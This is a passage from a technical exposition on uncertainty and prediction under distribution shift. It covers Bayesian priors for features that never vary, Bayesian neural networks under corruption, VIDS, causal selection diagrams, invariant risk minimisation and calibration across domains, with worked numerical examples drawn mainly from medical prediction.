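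Causal knowledge can help to draw up that list. If only the distribution of ancestry differs between populations, as in the earlier genetic example, then w depends on ancestry alone, and the check needs only functions of ancestry. But no list of functions helps when P(Y|X) changes. Suppose a new treatment lowers the true risk of the high-risk patients from 30% to 20%. The predictor that passed every check on the source still predicts 30% for them, and more source data would not correct it.

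## Bayesian uncertainty and the role of the prior where data are missing

Reweighting and multicalibration give no guarantee for target inputs that never occur in the source. A Bayesian model still returns a finite interval for them. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameters θ of P(Y|X), and updates it with the data to obtain a posterior. Its prediction for a new input x averages over the posterior:

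p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | data) dθ.

Bayesian inference is attractive under dataset shift because of two claims: a change in P(X) needs no correction, and uncertainty grows away from the data. The first claim depends on a correct model of P(Y|X), and the second on a meaningful prior.

### Why a change in P(X) needs no correction

Let η be the parameters of P(X). If θ and η are independent in the prior, then

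p(θ, η | data) ∝ [p(η) ∏ p(xᵢ | η)] × [p(θ) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)].

Only the second bracket contains θ, so the input distribution has no effect on the posterior for θ. The same posterior then applies to every target with the same P(Y|X), and the analyst does not need w(x).

The independence of θ and η fits a causal model where P(X) and P(Y|X) are separate mechanisms. It fails if the outcome causes the inputs, because a change in P(Y) then alters both. In a simulation in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022), an unweighted model that could represent the true relation did as well as a weighted one under covariate shift. In the same simulation under label shift, where P(Y) changes, leaving out the weights increased the error whether or not the model could represent the relation.

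The argument also requires some value of θ to give the true P(Y|X). Suppose the outcome is exactly x², source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the analyst fits a straight line with normally distributed errors. As source data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the line x − 1/6, with an error standard deviation of 0.075. Its 95% intervals cover 96% of source outcomes. If all target inputs lie between 0.98 and 1, the intervals cover none of the target outcomes, although overlap holds and P(Y|X) is unchanged.

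Shimodaira (2000) showed that a model with a fixed number of parameters converges to the best approximation for the source distribution when trained without importance weights, and to the best one for the target when trained with them. The two coincide if the model can represent the truth. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) extends this to kernel ridge regression, whose predictions equal the average predictions of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model with a prior over functions. Such models are flexible, but they can still be wrong, for example if they assume a smooth function and the true one has a jump, and then the weights may still be needed.

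### A feature that never varies in the source

Now suppose the model is correct:

Y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. There are enough data to determine w₁ almost exactly, but x₂ is zero in every source case. The likelihood then does not depend on w₂, so the posterior for w₂ equals its prior. Let this prior be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s. For a target case with x₂ = 3, uncertainty about w₂ adds 3²s² to the predictive variance, which is 9 if s = 1 and 0.09 if s = 0.1.

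| Prior standard deviation s | Half-width of the 90% interval | Coverage if w₂ = 0 | Coverage if w₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 91% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.2 | nearly 100% | 99% |

Both priors give the source data the same probability, so no amount of source data favours one over the other. An analyst could assume that all weights share one standard deviation and estimate it from the features that do vary. But this assumes that the unused feature resembles the others, which the analyst also cannot confirm from the source data.

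Probabilities depend on the prior in the same way. If a logistic model gives a risk of 88% at x₂ = 0, the averaged risk at x₂ = 3 is about 72% with s = 1 and still 88% with s = 0.1.

### Bayesian networks that do worse than ordinary ones

In the linear example, the prior affects the width of the interval but not its centre, because positive and negative values of w₂ cancel. In a neural network, the unused weight also changes the average prediction, because these values no longer cancel. For example, a common type of unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If such a unit receives only w₂x₂, with s = 1, its average output rises from 0 to 1.2 as x₂ goes from 0 to 3.

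*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows that relying on the prior can badly damage predictions when the inputs change. In the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, many pixels near the edge are black in every image. Their weights have no effect during training, so a Bayesian network draws them from the prior. When noise brightens those pixels, the network multiplies it by random weights. Standard training selects the single most probable set of weights, which pushes unused weights to zero, so the network ignores the noise.

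The problem also arises, even without constant pixels, when every training input satisfies a linear equation c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ = c₀. One combination of the first-layer weights and the bias then has no effect on the training predictions. If the weights have independent normal priors with equal variance, the posterior for this combination equals its prior. This also happens in convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, when all patches satisfy such an equation.

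The researchers sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an expensive but accurate method. They compared it with standard training and with mean-field variational inference, a cheaper approximation that treats the weights as independent. The table gives the accuracy of a fully connected network trained on clean MNIST images:

| Test images | Standard training | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Mean-field approximation |
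|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |

A Bayesian network can be more accurate than a standard one on source data but less accurate under shift. For a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian version was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the standard one on clean photographs, but on heavily pixelated ones its accuracy was only 44%, compared with 69% for the standard version.

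Two further results support the proposed mechanism. Noise along the 50 directions in which the MNIST training images vary least hurt the Bayesian network but hardly affected the standard one, while the two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. As the theory predicts, the mean-field approximation also did better than accurate sampling on most corruptions, partly because it approximates the posterior less well and usually cannot reproduce the prior along a combination of weights.

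The calibration results are more mixed. For smaller networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian version had a lower average calibration error than a single standard network. But under severe corruption, it did much worse than an ensemble of ten separately trained networks, and with pixelation or impulse noise it also did worse than the single network.

### Choosing a prior from the inputs

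As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior called EmpCov for the first layer. Along each principal direction of the training inputs, the prior's variance is α times the inputs' variance, plus a small constant ε. Weights for directions in which the inputs never vary therefore stay close to zero. EmpCov raised the accuracy of a convolutional network on MNIST with Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little against fog or changed brightness, which shift the average pixel value, so the researchers designed a second prior for those cases.

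In the linear example, EmpCov amounts to choosing a small s, which is right only if the unused feature does not matter. That assumption is sensible for noise in the corner of an image. But an indicator for heart surgery would also be constant in MSZ's records, and EmpCov would give it almost no weight. The model would then confidently treat AUMC's heart surgery patients much like patients with otherwise similar records, even though their rate of return or death was about a quarter of everyone else's.

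High variance in the training data doesn't prove that an input is relevant either. Izmailov and colleagues added ten pixels to the training images that revealed the digit, and removed this clue at test time. The added pixels varied a lot in training, so the EmpCov prior allowed them large weights. The fully connected network's accuracy was 87.0% with EmpCov, compared with 90.8% with the ordinary normal prior, and its probabilities were also worse with EmpCov.

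In *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, Wang and Aitchison (2022) note that the older Zellner's g-prior does the opposite of EmpCov and allows larger weights where inputs vary less. They suspect that it suits informative features measured on very different scales, while EmpCov suits images. Their own method, ShiftMatch, does not change the prior. It takes a batch of target inputs and transforms the activity in each layer so that its averages and spatial correlations match those in training. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it improved the performance of a Bayesian network by 24.6% and that of an ensemble by 12.4%, and the Bayesian network performed better than the ensemble. But ShiftMatch uses information about the target that the other methods lack, and it treats every difference in these statistics as corruption. It could therefore do harm by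 removing differences that come from a real change in the mix of patients.

### VIDS: a prior that depends on the new input

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, go further with Variational Inference under Distribution Shifts (VIDS), which lets the prior depend on the input whose outcome the model has to predict. They argue that a new input does not alter the classical posterior and therefore does not affect predictive uncertainty. The first claim is right, but the second does not follow. In the linear example, the posterior stays the same while the predictive variance rises by 9s² as x₂ goes from 0 to 3. Classical Bayes does lack a way to learn s from the source.

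For a yes-or-no outcome, let pᵢ(θ) be the predicted probability at training input i and p*(θ) the one at the new input. The VIDS prior is

p(θ | inputs) ∝ [∏ pᵢ(θ)(1 − pᵢ(θ))] × p*(θ)(1 − p*(θ)).

Each factor is largest when the prediction is 50%, so the prior favours parameters that give predictions near 50% at the training inputs and at the new input. The training outcomes then move the predictions away from 50% wherever there are data.

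In the logistic version of the unused-feature example, the training cases do not restrict w₂, so the last factor alone determines its distribution given the other parameters. That factor spreads p* evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the averaged prediction exactly 50%. This holds for every nonzero x₂, however small, even if the risk at x₂ = 0 is 88%. Given the other parameters, the prior standard deviation of w₂ is about 0.6 if the new case has x₂ = 3 and about 6 if x₂ = 0.3. A real relation between x₂ and the outcome would not depend on which patient arrives next, so this prior is better read as a rule for being cautious than as a belief about w₂.

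In practice VIDS won't necessarily jump to 50% like this, because it only approximates the posterior. It keeps most of the prediction network fixed and gives the last layer's weights a normal distribution. A second network computes this distribution from the new input and a summary of the training inputs.

Training the second network requires examples of shifted inputs, which the analyst does not have. VIDS imitates them with small bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the source data. These samples often differ from the full data by chance, and VIDS treats the differences as shifts. The training objective rewards good average performance across the samples and penalises how much it varies between them.

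The accompanying theorem divides the inputs into k bins and assumes that every bin in the target also occurs in the source. Then, for any tolerance and any probability below 1, there is a sample size m and a number of samples L such that, with at least that probability, at least one sample matches the target's bin shares within the tolerance. The theorem does not guarantee that the resulting predictions are calibrated, or show which sample matches.

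The number of samples needed can be very large. In the earlier example, group B makes up 10% of the source and 50% of the target. Only about one in 17,000 samples of 20 source cases contains between 9 and 11 from B, so it takes about 50,000 draws to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. The settings that Slavutsky and Blei report imply at most 1,500 draws per experiment. Samples of two cases would contain one from each group 18% of the time, but they are too small to imitate a shift across many kinds of input.

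In the first simulation, the true relation is a straight line, with source inputs between 0 and 0.5 and target inputs between 0 and 1. VIDS had a root mean squared error of 0.068, and its three competitors, all based on distance from the training data, had errors between 0.081 and 0.488. It was also the only method to reproduce how the noise grows with x. The second simulation is a classification task with the middle of the input range missing from training. VIDS tied for the highest accuracy, at 90.0%, and had the lowest calibration error, 0.011 compared with 0.018 for the next best. In both simulations the true relation continues smoothly where training data are missing, which favours extrapolation.

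In tests on real data, VIDS had the highest accuracy on all six image classification tasks and the lowest or a comparable error on all three regression datasets. These tests reported neither calibration nor coverage, so they are only indirect evidence about uncertainty. The source and target data also overlapped substantially by design. In the image tasks, for example, the kind of image that made up 90% of the target made up 10% of the source.

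### Shifts that resampling cannot imitate

Every bootstrap sample consists of source cases, so x₂ is always zero in the unused-feature example, and no sample from MSZ contains a heart surgery patient. When target inputs fall in empty bins, Slavutsky and Blei drop those bins and apply the theorem to the rest, so the result does not cover the missing patients. The resampled cases also keep their source outcomes, so apart from chance variation they cannot reproduce the effect of a new treatment or any other change in P(Y|X).

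*VIDS-Seg* (Fischer and Özkan Elsen, 2026) adapts VIDS to outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound images, trains it on adults and tests it on children, who fall outside the range of the training data. In every age group, its outlines were about as accurate as those of competing methods, and its uncertainty estimates better showed where in the image the errors were. For infants, it also estimated more accurately how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat.

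Resampling adult data cannot produce infant data, so VIDS-Seg cannot have learned this shift from examples. The improvement may come from the adaptive prior or from training on many varied samples. This result is good evidence that the method can direct a doctor's attention to doubtful parts of an image, but identifying where errors are likely is a weaker property than calibration.

### What kind of assumption a prior is

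If the true w₂ is a random draw from the analyst's prior, a Bayesian 90% interval covers the outcome with probability 90% at every input, including x₂ = 3. This is consistent with the proof that no useful method guarantees coverage at every input, because that proof concerns coverage under every possible P(Y|X), while the Bayesian probability is an average over them, weighted by the prior. The 90% figure therefore depends on the choice of prior. If w₂ is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the analyst who chose s = 1 gets 90% coverage at x₂ = 3, and the one who chose s = 0.1 gets 41%.

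In this sense a prior is an assumption about how the data arise, because it assigns probabilities to the possible relations between inputs and outcome. It is not a causal assumption, since w₂ only describes how outcomes differ between cases with different values of x₂. One could use the same prior whether x₂ affects the outcome, results from it, or shares a cause with it.

The distinction matters when someone changes x₂ deliberately. Let x₂ be the dose of a drug that no source patient received. If doctors at the target hospital give it mainly to the sickest patients, w₂ reflects both the drug's effect and how sick those patients were, unless the other inputs fully record how sick each patient is. If the doctors assigned doses at random, w₂ would reflect the drug's effect alone. A wide prior may be compatible with both values of w₂, but it can't show which one applies.

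Causal knowledge can sometimes fully determine the prior. In the earlier example, the monitor's brand is irrelevant to the outcome given the other features, so its weight is zero. But an arrow from the drug to the outcome allows an effect of any size, so the interval's width still depends on s.

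## Guarantees that rest on causal structure

Reweighting, multicalibration and the Bayesian argument for ignoring P(X) all assume that P(Y|X) stays the same, but none of them justifies that assumption. Knowledge of how the data arise can justify it. Such knowledge can also show, before any target outcomes are observed, that P(Y|X) will stay the same for one choice of features but not for another.

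### Predicting an effect and predicting a cause

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* gives a more precise causal justification for assuming covariate shift. It assumes that when X causes Y, the mechanism P(Y|X) is independent of the cause's distribution P(X), meaning neither contains information about the other. A change in P(X) is then no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X). The paper's example is gene splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin copies of genes. Genomes differ statistically between species, but the basic splicing machinery has probably stayed much the same, so a model of splicing in one species may also work for another.

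This argument makes its conclusion plausible but does not prove it. It fails if someone changes both factors at once, as a hospital might by admitting sicker patients and hiring specialists to treat them. The paper also assumes that no hidden variable affects both X and Y. Even when P(Y|X) is unchanged, a model too simple to represent it may need reweighting.

If Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X|Y), and unlabelled target inputs can reveal a change in P(Y) whenever different distributions of Y always produce different distributions of X. In the earlier example with two possible targets, the share of cases with X = 1 revealed such a change.

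The joint distribution of two variables does not determine which one is the cause, because a model in either direction can produce it. Assuming that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise usually identifies the direction, but not when the function is linear and both the cause and the noise are normally distributed.

Medical records usually contain both causes and effects of the outcome. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) notes that the covariate shift assumption then holds only if the domain does not directly influence the effects. A change between domains in how symptoms arise would violate this assumption.

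### A cause and a symptom

Suppose a cause C has a standard normal distribution, and

Y = C + e, S = mY + u,

where S is a symptom and the noise terms e and u are independent and normal with variance 1. In the source, m = 1. The best prediction from both features is (C + S)/2, and its errors have variance 1/2, so a 90% interval has a half-width of 1.645 × √½ = 1.163. The best prediction from C alone is C itself, with an error variance of 1 and a half-width of 1.645.

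Now let m change in the target, perhaps because another laboratory measures the symptom differently. The error of the two-feature model becomes

Y − (C + S)/2 = ½(1 − m)C + (1 − m/2)e − u/2,

which has variance (m² − 3m + 3)/2. The model that uses only C is unaffected.

| m in the target | Squared error, both features | Coverage, both features | Squared error, C alone | Coverage, C alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
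| 2 | 0.5 | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| 1 (as in the source) | 0.5 | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 79% | 1 | 90% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 66% | 1 | 90% |
| −1 | 3.5 | 47% | 1 | 90% |

When m is 0.5, the symptom still makes predictions more accurate, but the intervals are too narrow. Using both features gives the lowest squared error for any m between about 0.38 and 2.62, but the intervals reach the stated 90% coverage only when m is between 1 and 2. At m = 2 the coverage is right only by coincidence, because the intervals are off-centre for most patients and wider than necessary.

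Nothing has changed for a model that uses only C, but P(Y|C,S) has changed for a model that uses both C and S, so for that model this is a conditional shift rather than a covariate shift. Weighted conformal prediction does not repair the two-feature model's intervals. In the source, the errors have the same distribution at every combination of C and S, so any weighting of the inputs leaves the half-width at 1.163.

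An analyst who knows the equations but not the new m can do better by estimating m from unlabelled target inputs, since the covariance of C and S equals m. The best prediction is then (C + mS)/(1 + m²), with a half-width of 1.645/√(1 + m²). For m = −1, this gives 90% coverage with the original half-width of 1.163.

### Reading safe features from a graph

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) records such knowledge in a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes, each with an arrow to a variable whose mechanism may differ between source and target. All other variables are assumed to have the same mechanism in both.

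Whether a set of features is safe, meaning that P(Y | features) is the same in source and target, then depends on the paths between the selection nodes and Y. A set of features blocks a path if either condition holds:

- The path passes through a feature in the set that has an arrow pointing away from it along the path.
- Two arrows on the path meet head to head at a variable, and neither that variable nor any of its effects is in the set.

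Features are safe if they block every path. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) add in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that the converse, that safe features block every path, holds only if no exact cancellation hides a dependence.

For the cause and the symptom, the rule gives the following answers:

| Mechanism that changes | C alone | S alone | C and S |
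|---|---|---|---|
| The distribution of C | Safe | Not safe | Safe |
| How Y produces S | Safe | Not safe | Not safe |
| How C produces Y | Not safe | Not safe | Not safe |

In the second row, the arrows from the selection node and from Y both point to S. Once we know a patient's symptom, knowing which hospital measured it gives us more information about Y. The test order in the earlier sepsis example causes problems for the same reason.

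A feature can be safe to use under shift without being a cause of Y. Kostin and colleagues note that, if there are no hidden common causes, a predictor can keep every feature except the direct effects of Y whose mechanisms change and everything downstream of them. In their example, Y has two causes and two symptoms, and all noise has variance 1. Both causes and one symptom shift by t. The squared error in the target domain is 1 with the causes alone and 1/2 with the stable symptom added. With all four features it is 1/3 + t²/9, which is the lowest of the three until t reaches about 1.22 and then grows without limit.

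The diagram has to come from outside the data. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a treatment trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treatment succeeds for 62% of people with high scores on a language test and 38% of people with low scores. Half of the people in Los Angeles score high, compared with 65% in New York. What success rate should we expect in New York?

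- If language skill itself affects the response, and only its distribution differs, reweighting gives 54%.
- If the score merely reflects age, and the cities have the same ages but New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the rate is 50%, as in Los Angeles.
- If the score merely reflects age and New York is older, the rate could be 60%. This follows if the treatment succeeds for 70% of old people and 30% of young people, and if 80% of the old and 20% of the young score high in both cities.

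All three accounts fit the trial and the test scores. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over to another population, and by what formula, depends on causal relations and not on the statistics alone. They acknowledge that knowing which mechanisms differ between populations takes more than the causal graph of one population.

### Testing for invariance across source domains

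Several labelled source domains can replace some of this knowledge. Invariant causal prediction, as Kostin and colleagues describe it, tests every subset of features to see whether P(Y | subset) is the same in all source domains. It then returns the features shared by every subset that passes. If the mechanism for Y never changes and nothing is confounded, the full set of direct causes passes, so the method returns only direct causes.

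The method may return too few of the causes. Suppose two source domains differ only in m. The subset {C} passes, but so does the empty set, because the overall distribution of Y is the same in both domains. The two subsets share no features, so the method returns nothing. If the distribution of C also differs between the domains, {C} is the only subset that passes. Kostin and colleagues report that in practice the result is often empty or contains only a few of the causes.

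Predicting from only some of the causes can also be unsafe. In their example with two causes, suppose the source domains differ only in the first. The method then returns that cause alone. If the second cause later shifts by t, predictions are off by t on average.

### Calibration in every domain

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, check the model's output instead of subsets of its features. In their example, a model predicts lung cancer from smoking, signs of infection in chest X-rays, and technicians' marks on those X-rays. Smoking habits and marks vary between hospitals, but the effect of smoking and the signs of infection do not. If patients with a predicted risk of 90% have cancer 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% in another, the model may be relying on the marks.

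A model f is calibrated in every domain if, for each domain e and each prediction p,

E[Y | f(X) = p, domain e] = p.

Since e does not appear on the right-hand side, the outcome has the same frequency at a given prediction in every domain. Wald and colleagues call such a classifier invariant. Conversely, if a classifier is invariant, replacing each prediction with the outcome's frequency at that prediction makes it calibrated in every domain, without raising its squared error in any of them. Ordinary recalibration on pooled data does not achieve this, because errors in different domains can cancel.

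A model that is calibrated in each source domain is also calibrated in any mixture of those domains, without further assumptions. But a new hospital is rarely a mixture of old ones, and with too few source domains, a model can be calibrated in all of them by accident. For example, the prediction (2/3)S ignores the cause, yet in source domains with m = 1 and m = 0.5, the average outcome at each predicted value equals that value. In a new domain with m = −1, the correct prediction would be −(2/3)S, so every prediction has the wrong sign.

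A third domain removes this possibility. For a linear prediction aC + bS, the calibration condition is

2b²m² + 2b(a − 1)m + a² + b² − a = 0.

If b is not zero, this quadratic equation in m has at most two solutions. A prediction that is calibrated at three different values of m must therefore have b = 0, so it does not depend on the symptom and is calibrated for every other m too. The only such predictions are C and the constant 0. The constant is calibrated because the average outcome is the same in all domains, which is why calibration needs a second criterion such as low squared error. Also checking the error variance would have ruled out (2/3)S with only two domains, since its variance is 2/3 in one and 4/3 in the other.

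Wald and colleagues prove two general results of this kind:

- Theorem 1 concerns a yes-or-no outcome with the same frequency in every domain. Given the outcome, all features are normally distributed, and d of them have means and covariances that vary between domains. If a linear classifier is calibrated in more than 2d source domains, it gives these d features no weight.
- Theorem 2 concerns a numerical outcome with c causes, whose distribution may shift, and d symptoms that respond differently to the outcome in each domain. A linear model that is calibrated in enough source domains uses the true coefficients of the causes and ignores the symptoms. "Enough" means more than c + d + 1 domains, or more than the larger of c + 2 and d if the model's stated variance is also calibrated.

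In both cases the model is then calibrated in every domain of the same kind, including ones very different from the sources. Both theorems assume there are no special coincidences between domains, such as two being identical. Theorem 2 also requires the average outcome to differ between at least two domains.

The main practical obstacle is the number of domains required. With 100 varying features, Theorem 1 needs at least 201 domains. A special case, in which the varying features have independent noise of equal size within each domain, needs 102. Three hospitals, as in the Dutch intensive care study, would be enough to rule out one varying feature. The theorems also assume exact calibration and unlimited data from each domain. With finite samples, domains that differ only slightly give almost no protection, because a model that relies on a varying feature may look calibrated in all of them.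 Wald and colleagues treat the theory more as motivation for their training method than as a justification of it.

### Why invariant risk minimisation can miss the invariant predictor

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a popular method that has the same goal and trains a representation of the inputs. It selects the representation with the lowest average loss among those on which a single classifier is optimal in every source domain. In the last example, with m = 1 and m = 0.5, C and (2/3)S both meet this optimality condition and have an average squared error of 1, so IRM's objective does not favour the cause.

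*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM with unlimited data from each domain. The model has features whose relation to the outcome is fixed across domains and d features whose relation to it varies. If the observed inputs are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than d domains. With d or fewer domains, IRM relies on the varying features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower loss than the best invariant one.

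The result for nonlinear functions concerns IRM as people train it in practice, with a penalty in place of the strict condition. Some predictor nearly minimises the penalised loss and almost coincides with the invariant predictor on the source domains. But in any domain far enough from the sources, it behaves on nearly all inputs like a predictor from ordinary training. If the relation between the varying features and the outcome is reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The penalty restricts the predictor only where there are source data, so it gives no guarantee in distant domains, where a guarantee would be most useful.

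*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that IRM with a linear classifier on top can miss the invariant predictor even with unlimited data from infinitely many domains. Wald and colleagues describe the two-feature problem behind this work, in which the outcome is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature matches the outcome with a fixed probability, and the second matches it with a probability that varies between domains.

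Suppose the first feature is right 90% of the time, and the second is right 90% of the time in one source domain and 80% in the other. With squared error and predictions between −1 and 1, the IRM condition only requires that multiplying all the predictions by a constant would not reduce the error in any domain. One can solve for the predictors that satisfy this. The one with the lowest average error always sides with the first feature, but the second feature affects how confident it is:

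| | Stated probability that the first feature is right | Frequency in source 1 | Frequency in source 2 | Frequency when the second feature is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The features agree | 98% | 99% | 97% | 50% |
| The features disagree | 65% | 50% | 69% | 99% |

This predictor satisfies the IRM condition in every possible domain of this kind, so adding more domains would not exclude it. Its average squared error in the two sources is 0.27, compared with 0.36 for the invariant predictor, which always states 90%. Both are 90% accurate in every domain, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem. Requiring calibration in every domain does exclude the unreliable predictor, because outcomes are then compared with each stated probability separately, and 65% matches neither 50% nor 69%.

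### When the invariant features are hard to find

A further obstacle is computation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct problems in which the outcome depends on one hidden combination of a few of the many features. An additional feature is related to the outcome differently in each domain, and two domains are enough for the construction. The data determine this invariant combination, and an exhaustive search finds it with a moderate number of samples, but the search takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm for finding it would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that the researchers assume to be hard.

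This result depends on a hardness assumption that nobody has proved, and it describes the worst case, so a typical medical dataset may still be tractable. Still, it means that failing to find invariant features is not evidence that none exist.

Zhou and colleagues also study how much the domains must differ. They measure diversity by γ, the largest typical difference between domains in the average of a spurious feature, given the invariant features. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. In their linear model with normally distributed data, with k invariant dimensions out of d, the number of samples needed per domain is proportional to

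k(d − k) / (number of domains × γ²).

Doubling the number of domains halves this requirement, and doubling the differences between them cuts it to a quarter. The differences must also cover every spurious direction. For example, data from a hundred hospitals that all use the same X-ray equipment can't show how much a model depends on that equipment.

### Choosing between feature sets with a few target labels

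An analyst who cannot tell which features are safe to use may be able to choose them with a few target labels. Kostin and colleagues study this for linear regression with plentiful source data. The analyst uses partial causal knowledge to list candidate feature sets, then trains one model on the source data for each set. The margin Δ is a candidate model's squared error on the target minus that of the best candidate.

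Their procedure first discards candidates that do clearly worse than a model trained on the target labels alone. It then combines the remaining candidates, discards those whose predictions are too far from the combination, and repeats. With two candidates, it performs as well as the better one once the number of target labels exceeds both a constant times 1/Δ and a minimum that grows slightly faster than the number of features. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target labels may instead require on the order of 1/Δ² labels.

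They also prove that the dependence on 1/Δ is unavoidable. For some constant c, any algorithm that uses fewer than c/Δ labels has, on at least one problem, at least a fixed probability of exceeding the best linear predictor's error by Δ/8 or more. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after large shifts. In the cause-and-symptom example, the two models' squared errors differ by 2.5 if m = −1 and by 0.125 if m = 0.5. With 1/Δ scaling, choosing the better model takes about 20 times as many labels at m = 0.5 as at m = −1.

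However, the procedure chooses features by squared error, which does not guarantee coverage. At m = 0.5 it would correctly choose both features, but intervals calibrated on the source data would cover only 79% of target outcomes. The analyst should therefore set aside some target labels to recalibrate the half-width, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. With enough labels, the half-width becomes 1.54, which gives 90% coverage and is still narrower than the 1.645 for C alone.

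### Bounds when the graph does not settle the answer

Without target labels, the source data and the selection diagram may not determine a model's target error. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) compute the worst error compatible with both. The same approach applies to any average over the target, including the share of cases a prediction set misses.

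The method works because discrete variables allow only finitely many mechanisms. If X and Y are each either 0 or 1, a case can respond to X in four ways: Y is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Any structural causal model in which X affects Y, even one with a hidden common cause, then reduces to eight probabilities, one for each combination of a value of X and a type of response. The method searches for the probabilities that maximize the target error while reproducing the source data and keeping the shared mechanisms equal. For larger problems it uses neural networks and a gradient search, which may stop short of the true maximum and so report a bound that is too low.

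One of their examples shows why such a calculation can be better than a rule like "use only the causes". A classifier that uses the causes and an unstable feature makes almost no errors in the two source domains but is wrong about half the time in the target. A classifier that uses only the causes is wrong 20% of the time in all three domains. A third classifier, which uses only an effect of the outcome whose mechanism is stable, is wrong at most 5% of the time in each domain.

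In the cause-and-symptom example, if m could take any value, the worst-case coverage of the two-feature intervals would be zero, while intervals based on C alone would still guarantee 90%. If the diagram omits an arrow from the selection node to a mechanism that changes, the true error can exceed the bound. The method also assumes overlap, because it requires every combination of values to have positive probability in every domain.

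*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that is meant to work with one source domain and no causal graph. It assumes that Y = g(X) + ε, where g is the causal prediction and the noise ε is independent of g(X). The average squared error of g is then the same at every predicted value, so the method penalises predictors whose average squared error varies with the prediction. This is equivalent to creating artificial domains by reweighting cases according to their predictions, and requiring the error to be equal in all of them.

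No single distribution can confirm that the equation describes a causal mechanism, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Other predictors may also have constant error. In the cause-and-symptom example, C has an error variance of 1 at every predicted value and (C + S)/2 has an error variance of 1/2, so both pass. The method would choose (C + S)/2, which is unsafe, because it is more accurate. Yang and colleagues add an orthogonality condition under which the causal prediction is the most accurate one that passes, but that condition must fail in this example. Without it, the method still protects against certain changes in the inputs. However, the artificial domains are created by reweighting the inputs, which leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so they can't reproduce a change in m.

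### What a graph does not supply

A graph can show that C is safe, but it does not remove the need for overlap in C. For values of C that never occur in the source, the example relies on its linear equation, which is not part of the graph.

The mechanism for Y must also be stable. Wald and colleagues assume this by allowing no arrow from the domain to Y, an assumption that is hard to justify for hospitals.

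*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) shows that a stable effect of Y can sometimes compensate for an unstable mechanism. Suppose that, among patients with a certain value of C, a laboratory reading averages 5 in those with a disease and 1 in those without it, in every hospital. If the reading averages 2 among such patients in the target hospital, 25% of them must have the disease, since 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2. The calculation needs target inputs but no target labels. It works only if the two averages differ from each other and each is the same in every hospital, and target inputs alone can't confirm the second condition.

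Hidden confounding can make prediction intervals unreliable under shift even when the input is a direct cause of the outcome. Suppose doctors at the source hospital give a higher drug dose C to patients with more severe disease, but the records omit the severity H. Let C = H + noise and let the outcome be Y = C + H + noise, where H and the two noise terms each have variance 1. The best prediction from the dose is then 1.5C, and its 90% intervals have a half-width of 2.01. At the target hospital, a new protocol sets doses without regard to severity but keeps the same overall distribution of doses. The drug's effect is unchanged, but coverage falls to 80% because a high dose no longer indicates severe disease. As with the unrecorded groups A and B earlier, comparing the inputs reveals no shift.

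## Proofs that robust behaviour implies a causal model

A causal graph can show which predictors will stay reliable, but other kinds of knowledge might show this too. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent cannot adapt to a large enough family of shifts without causal knowledge. An agent here is anything that bases a decision on inputs, including a classifier.

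The earlier example with two possible targets shows why causal direction matters. In the source, X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y equals X 80% of the time. These data fit X causing Y and Y causing X equally well. The agent then has to predict Y from X in a target where someone has changed every X of 0 to 1 and every X of 1 to 0.

- If X causes Y, the outcome responds to the new value, so predicting that Y equals X is still right 80% of the time.
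- If Y causes X, the reversal comes too late to affect the outcome. The same rule is now right only 20% of the time, and the opposite rule is right 80% of the time.

An agent can't use source data to distinguish the two cases. Target inputs don't help either, because X is still 1 half the time. An agent that reliably makes the better prediction must therefore have some other information about the causal direction.

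### The decision task and the theorems

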